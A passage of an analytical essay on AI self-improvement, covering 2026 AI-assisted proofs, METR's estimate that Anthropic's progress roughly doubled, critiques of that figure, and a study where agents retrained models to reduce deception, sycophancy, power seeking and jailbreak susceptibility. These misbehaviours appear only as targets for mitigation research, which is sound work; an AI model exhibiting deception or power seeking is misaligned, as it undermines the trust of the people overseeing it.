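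AlphaZero did not face any such barrier because it learned from no human games, and it developed useful concepts that Schut and colleagues did not find in human play. The hypothesis concerns systems that learn from people, so this result does not count against it. The result does show that a system with a fixed design can develop new concepts if it can learn from something other than human examples, though a board game is a limited setting with exact rules and an unambiguous result.

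The 2026 proofs test the hypothesis more directly, because the models that produced them learned from human writing. The quasi-Riemann proof fits the hypothesis well, since experts found that it combines old ideas in new ways. The invariant subspace counterexample seems to fit too. It is less clear whether the Riemann proof does. It uses human tools, but its chain of √*x* theta lifts that stands in for repeated zeros might count as a new concept if mathematicians come to use it for other purposes.

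None of this proves that there is a barrier. A good solver doesn't need to invent new ideas when old ones are enough, so we would expect a system to recombine old ideas with or without the barrier. Most human proofs also recombine existing tools. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by connecting elliptic curves with symmetric functions called modular forms, which doesn't show that he couldn't have formed a new concept.

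A decisive test would need a problem that nobody can solve without a new concept, and mathematicians have no reliable way of identifying one in advance. The Riemann hypothesis was a leading candidate until 2026. Experts expected it to need new mathematics partly because the known methods had failed for so long, but they underestimated what those methods could still achieve. The possibility that AI systems can't leave the space of human concepts therefore matters less than it first appears, because that space evidently contains solutions that human groups had failed to find for more than a century.

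The premise may also be getting weaker. Developers now train models on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, including proofs in Lean. DeepMind built AlphaProof from a language model and then trained it on formal mathematics, roughly as it had trained AlphaZero on chess. A proof checker accepts any valid argument, however strange its concepts, so this kind of training could reward ideas that no person has written down. The system still starts with human definitions, though, and it may rarely move far enough from them to test whether others would be more useful.

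### Solvers with fixed designs

None of these systems redesigned its own hardware before solving a problem. AlphaZero changed only its weights. People directed the design and training of the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and those models did not rewrite their own architecture to work on a problem. AlphaEvolve made one of Google's training routines faster, which saves computing time but does not introduce a new way of thinking.

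These results suggest that a mind unlike a human one can find solutions that large human communities missed, and that it doesn't need to redesign itself to do so. The claim also needs evidence that an AI that rebuilt itself would go further than the same AI left unchanged, which would require comparing the two on the same unsolved problems.

The year's results offer a rough comparison between successive generations of AI. According to Williams, a language model first resolved a somewhat famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement. Over that time, mathematicians' brains stayed the same while companies released better models, and the hardest problem that AI had helped to solve went from a somewhat famous one to the most famous of all. Better models are the obvious explanation, but companies also used more computing power for mathematics,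 and mathematicians like Alpöge became more skilled at working with AI. People led the development of those models, so the comparison is evidence about replacing a thinker with a better one, and much weaker evidence about a thinker that improves itself.

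## Measurements of what AI adds to AI research

The laboratories that made the models behind the 2026 proofs use AI to build their next models. AI agents write code, run experiments and analyse results, while people set the goals and do part of the research. This mix of people and AI is the closest real case of an intelligence working on its own substrate.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and saw data on headcount, AI use and computing power for training models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,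 adds that Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors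 do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of it might have shown what AI had contributed as well as how much. But METR said that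 much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described only "signs of life". The doubling in the speed of progress apparently did not come from major ideas that AI had found and developed without people.

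### How much faster the researchers became

To double the pace of progress, researchers must become much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses three steps to estimate how much faster they must become. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

1. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and on its training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. Suppose each used to supply half of it. Doubling the total then means raising the contribution of algorithms from 0.5 to 1.5, which is three times the old pace. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, the figure is 2.5. To allow for uncertainty about the size and causes of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
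2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need a larger boost just to keep up the new pace, and Cotra's rough guess is a factor of ten.

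Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to this guess, but such reports deserve some caution. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the survey was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Code output is also a poor measure of research progress. Thomas Kwa takes an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output to indicate a much smaller speed-up in research, though probably still more than twofold. One participant in the discussion of his analysis reported testing more product ideas than before, with about the same share turning out to be good. This would be expected if AI made each idea easier to test but didn't change which ideas people chose to try.

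Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Bostrom would call the researchers in the bubble a speed superintelligence. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring more people, however many it hired. If Cotra is right, this is a real case of a pace that no human group could match, which is possible under Trammell's ceiling on parallel work. It is not evidence of a difference in reach or form, because someone with ten times as many days would have the same ideas sooner.

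#### Whether AI deserves the credit

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's figure of 80 per cent. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, since extra ideas are worth little until someone tests them. METR's confidence that training compute was not the cause does not rule this out. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

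(labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (experimental computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>.

If labour and computing power both triple, progress becomes three times as fast. Tripling labour alone would make it 1.83 times as fast, and tripling computing power alone would make it 1.64 times as fast. After allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

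METR's defenders could fairly credit AI with making the extra computing power worth buying when the aim is to forecast the pace of AI progress. But the claim about substrates concerns what a better thinker adds, and a company can buy more experiments for thinkers of any quality.

AI can also speed up AI research without the speed-up sustaining itself, which is what Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September. They warn that AI may improve more at narrow tasks, such as optimising code against a benchmark, than at broader work. The loop could then improve narrow skills quickly but stall at the parts of research that need broader ones.

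### Where gains in capability come from

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outside estimates of training compute have usually been too high. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

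Other measurements also show that software has improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate of sixfold a year for modern models.

If algorithms were already supplying most of the progress, the researchers' speed-up may be smaller than Cotra's first step suggests. If their past share was 90 per cent, doubling total progress means raising their contribution from 0.9 to 1.9, about 2.1 times the old pace. On her other assumptions, that would have taken about 4.5 times as much labour at the start.

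Kaplan's article is mainly about *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. OpenAI had proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan objects that this measure misses the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of his examples from OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
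|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, yet o1 scored far higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. Much of the gain in this period therefore came after pretraining, when models practised on problems. This practice belongs to the memetic channel and changes the substrate only as learning does.

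Inventing a better training method changes the code, so it belongs to the genetic channel. By Kaplan's account, changes of this broad kind have contributed more than extra computing power, which supports the idea that redesigning a thinker can greatly improve it. But people devised most of the changes, and an ordinary idea could raise a capability score as easily as a strange one.

### Automated researchers against experienced people

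Anthropic's redactions hide what AI contributed to its main models, but a smaller study from the company's fellowship programme describes the methods that AI agents tried when doing research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to retrain small open models to misbehave less. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, helping with harmful requests, and *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

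Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. Other agents had prepared a survey of published methods for them to start from. Each agent then repeatedly proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and posted the result where the other four could read it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data.

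Three to five tests measured each kind of misbehaviour. Each test score showed how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven improvement. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third would get 0.4, the same as one that closed 40 per cent on all three. A method that made no progress on one test got an overall score of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one further test hidden from the agents. On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden test.

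For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years supplied 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could see their scores and try again, while the people submitted an idea and never learned its score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods per problem, against about four human ideas. If the quality of human and AI methods followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one. The agents would win most of the time without being better researchers. A fair test would give people the same number of attempts, or give the agents only one.

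#### What the agents proposed

Most of the methods were familiar. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an approach that people had published in 2023. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer one answer over another, usually with direct preference optimisation, a standard technique. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, agents combined ordinary safety training with a known way of editing the internal signal that makes a model refuse.

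Chen and colleagues had an AI judge score how novel the methods were. The winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In two further runs, the agents could use only methods that the judge considered sufficiently novel, and the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66. These winners did at least as well on the main tests. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method was much better than the usual one for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. Unusual methods can therefore work, but the agents rarely tried them unless required to. This is a small piece of evidence that AI agents can find less familiar solutions, though an AI judge's novelty score is far from showing that people could not have thought of them.

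The agents also depended on human knowledge. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published work from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Preventing the agents from reading one another's results lowered it from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Both comparisons used only one run per condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But starting from a human idea made no clear difference across 30 pairs of runs.

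In a last experiment, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 improved the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had raised the early version's score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets. The weaker model was improving a stronger one by changing its weights, but it could do so only by supplying training data. It could not invent a training method or redesign the model.

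### Judging ideas that nobody can quickly test

An agent that can test 150 methods in two days doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. Researchers often have to choose a method without testing many first, because a large experiment may take months or nobody knows how to score the result. Research taste matters most in these cases, and forecasters have mostly had to guess how good AI's taste is.

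*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 as a test. Human researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs in which the researchers were strongly confident in their ratings and the two scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time.

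The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs of proposals. Random guessing would usually score within about five points of 50 per cent, so this result is only modestly better than chance, and most other models did no better than guessing would. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Being good at those tests evidently has not made them as good at predicting which proposals researchers will prefer.

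It's less clear that the models have bad taste, because TASTE scores them on agreement with people, and the human researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions. Scoring by agreement with people also limited some of the tests of self-modifying programs.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) bears more directly on whether AI finds different kinds of solutions. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. *IdeaTaste* compared these proposals with the papers that people in those fields published in 2026. The models covered the same tasks and general methods as the human researchers, but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

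To test whether the AI proposals showed useful originality, experts reviewed them alongside real papers without knowing which were which. They rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests that today's models differ from people here mainly by having worse ideas. But nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the experts were only predicting success, and experts can misjudge unfamiliar ideas, as they did AlphaGo's Move 37.

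### Forecasts and their reasons

The speed-up METR measured surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra now calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this extrapolation naive.

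The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast in the same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a 2025 essay with Matthew Barnett, Erdil had argued that research requires many skills besides abstract reasoning, so AI would probably automate much of the rest of the economy before it could fully take over research.

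Patel and Erdil therefore disagree partly about how much mathematics resembles other work. A proof checker gives a clear answer within hours or days. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks that can be checked like this and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

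The contrast between Chen's agents and the TASTE results fits their description, at least for now. Whether it slows self-improvement depends on how much AI research can proceed through easy tests. Patel's forecast would be reasonable if most of it can, and Erdil's would be if the important decisions remain hard to check. None of these forecasts covers whether the resulting AI would find different kinds of solutions, and Patel even defines the milestones by what the best people can do.

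### Observations that would bear on kind

The measurements that companies are starting to publish don't show whether AI finds different kinds of improvements from human researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. A laboratory could have AI do all its research and make progress ten times as fast, yet still find the same improvements its staff would have found anyway.

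Researchers could look for a difference in form using material much like that of Chen and colleagues, whose agents described each of 1,601 methods before seeing how it performed. Experienced people could read those descriptions without the results and predict which methods would work. If the best methods regularly came from the ones people had dismissed, and people still couldn't explain the successes after studying them, the agents would be finding solutions of an unfamiliar kind. The same check would improve *IdeaTaste*, but it would require running the proposals that experts rated lowest.

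Reach is harder to test, because it concerns what people would fail to find. Competing laboratories offer a partial test. They employ thousands of researchers who work on similar problems and often keep their results secret, so they sometimes make the same discovery independently. If one company's AI found an important training method and no human team elsewhere found it for many years, despite strong incentives to look, that would be evidence of a difference in reach. The evidence would be stronger if those teams had plenty of computing power and had not handed the problem to their own AI systems. If people quickly rediscovered the method, that would be evidence against a difference in reach.

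Neither observation would show that self-redesign was responsible. To test that, a laboratory would need to give two copies of the same AI equal budgets. One could change its own architecture and training methods. The other would keep its design and spend its budget on more copies, better tools, longer records and more time. Both would then work on the same unsolved problems. If only the first copy solved some of them, and the second still failed with a hundred or a thousand times its original budget, the result would support the claim that self-redesign leads to different kinds of solutions. Measurements of speed can't provide that support.
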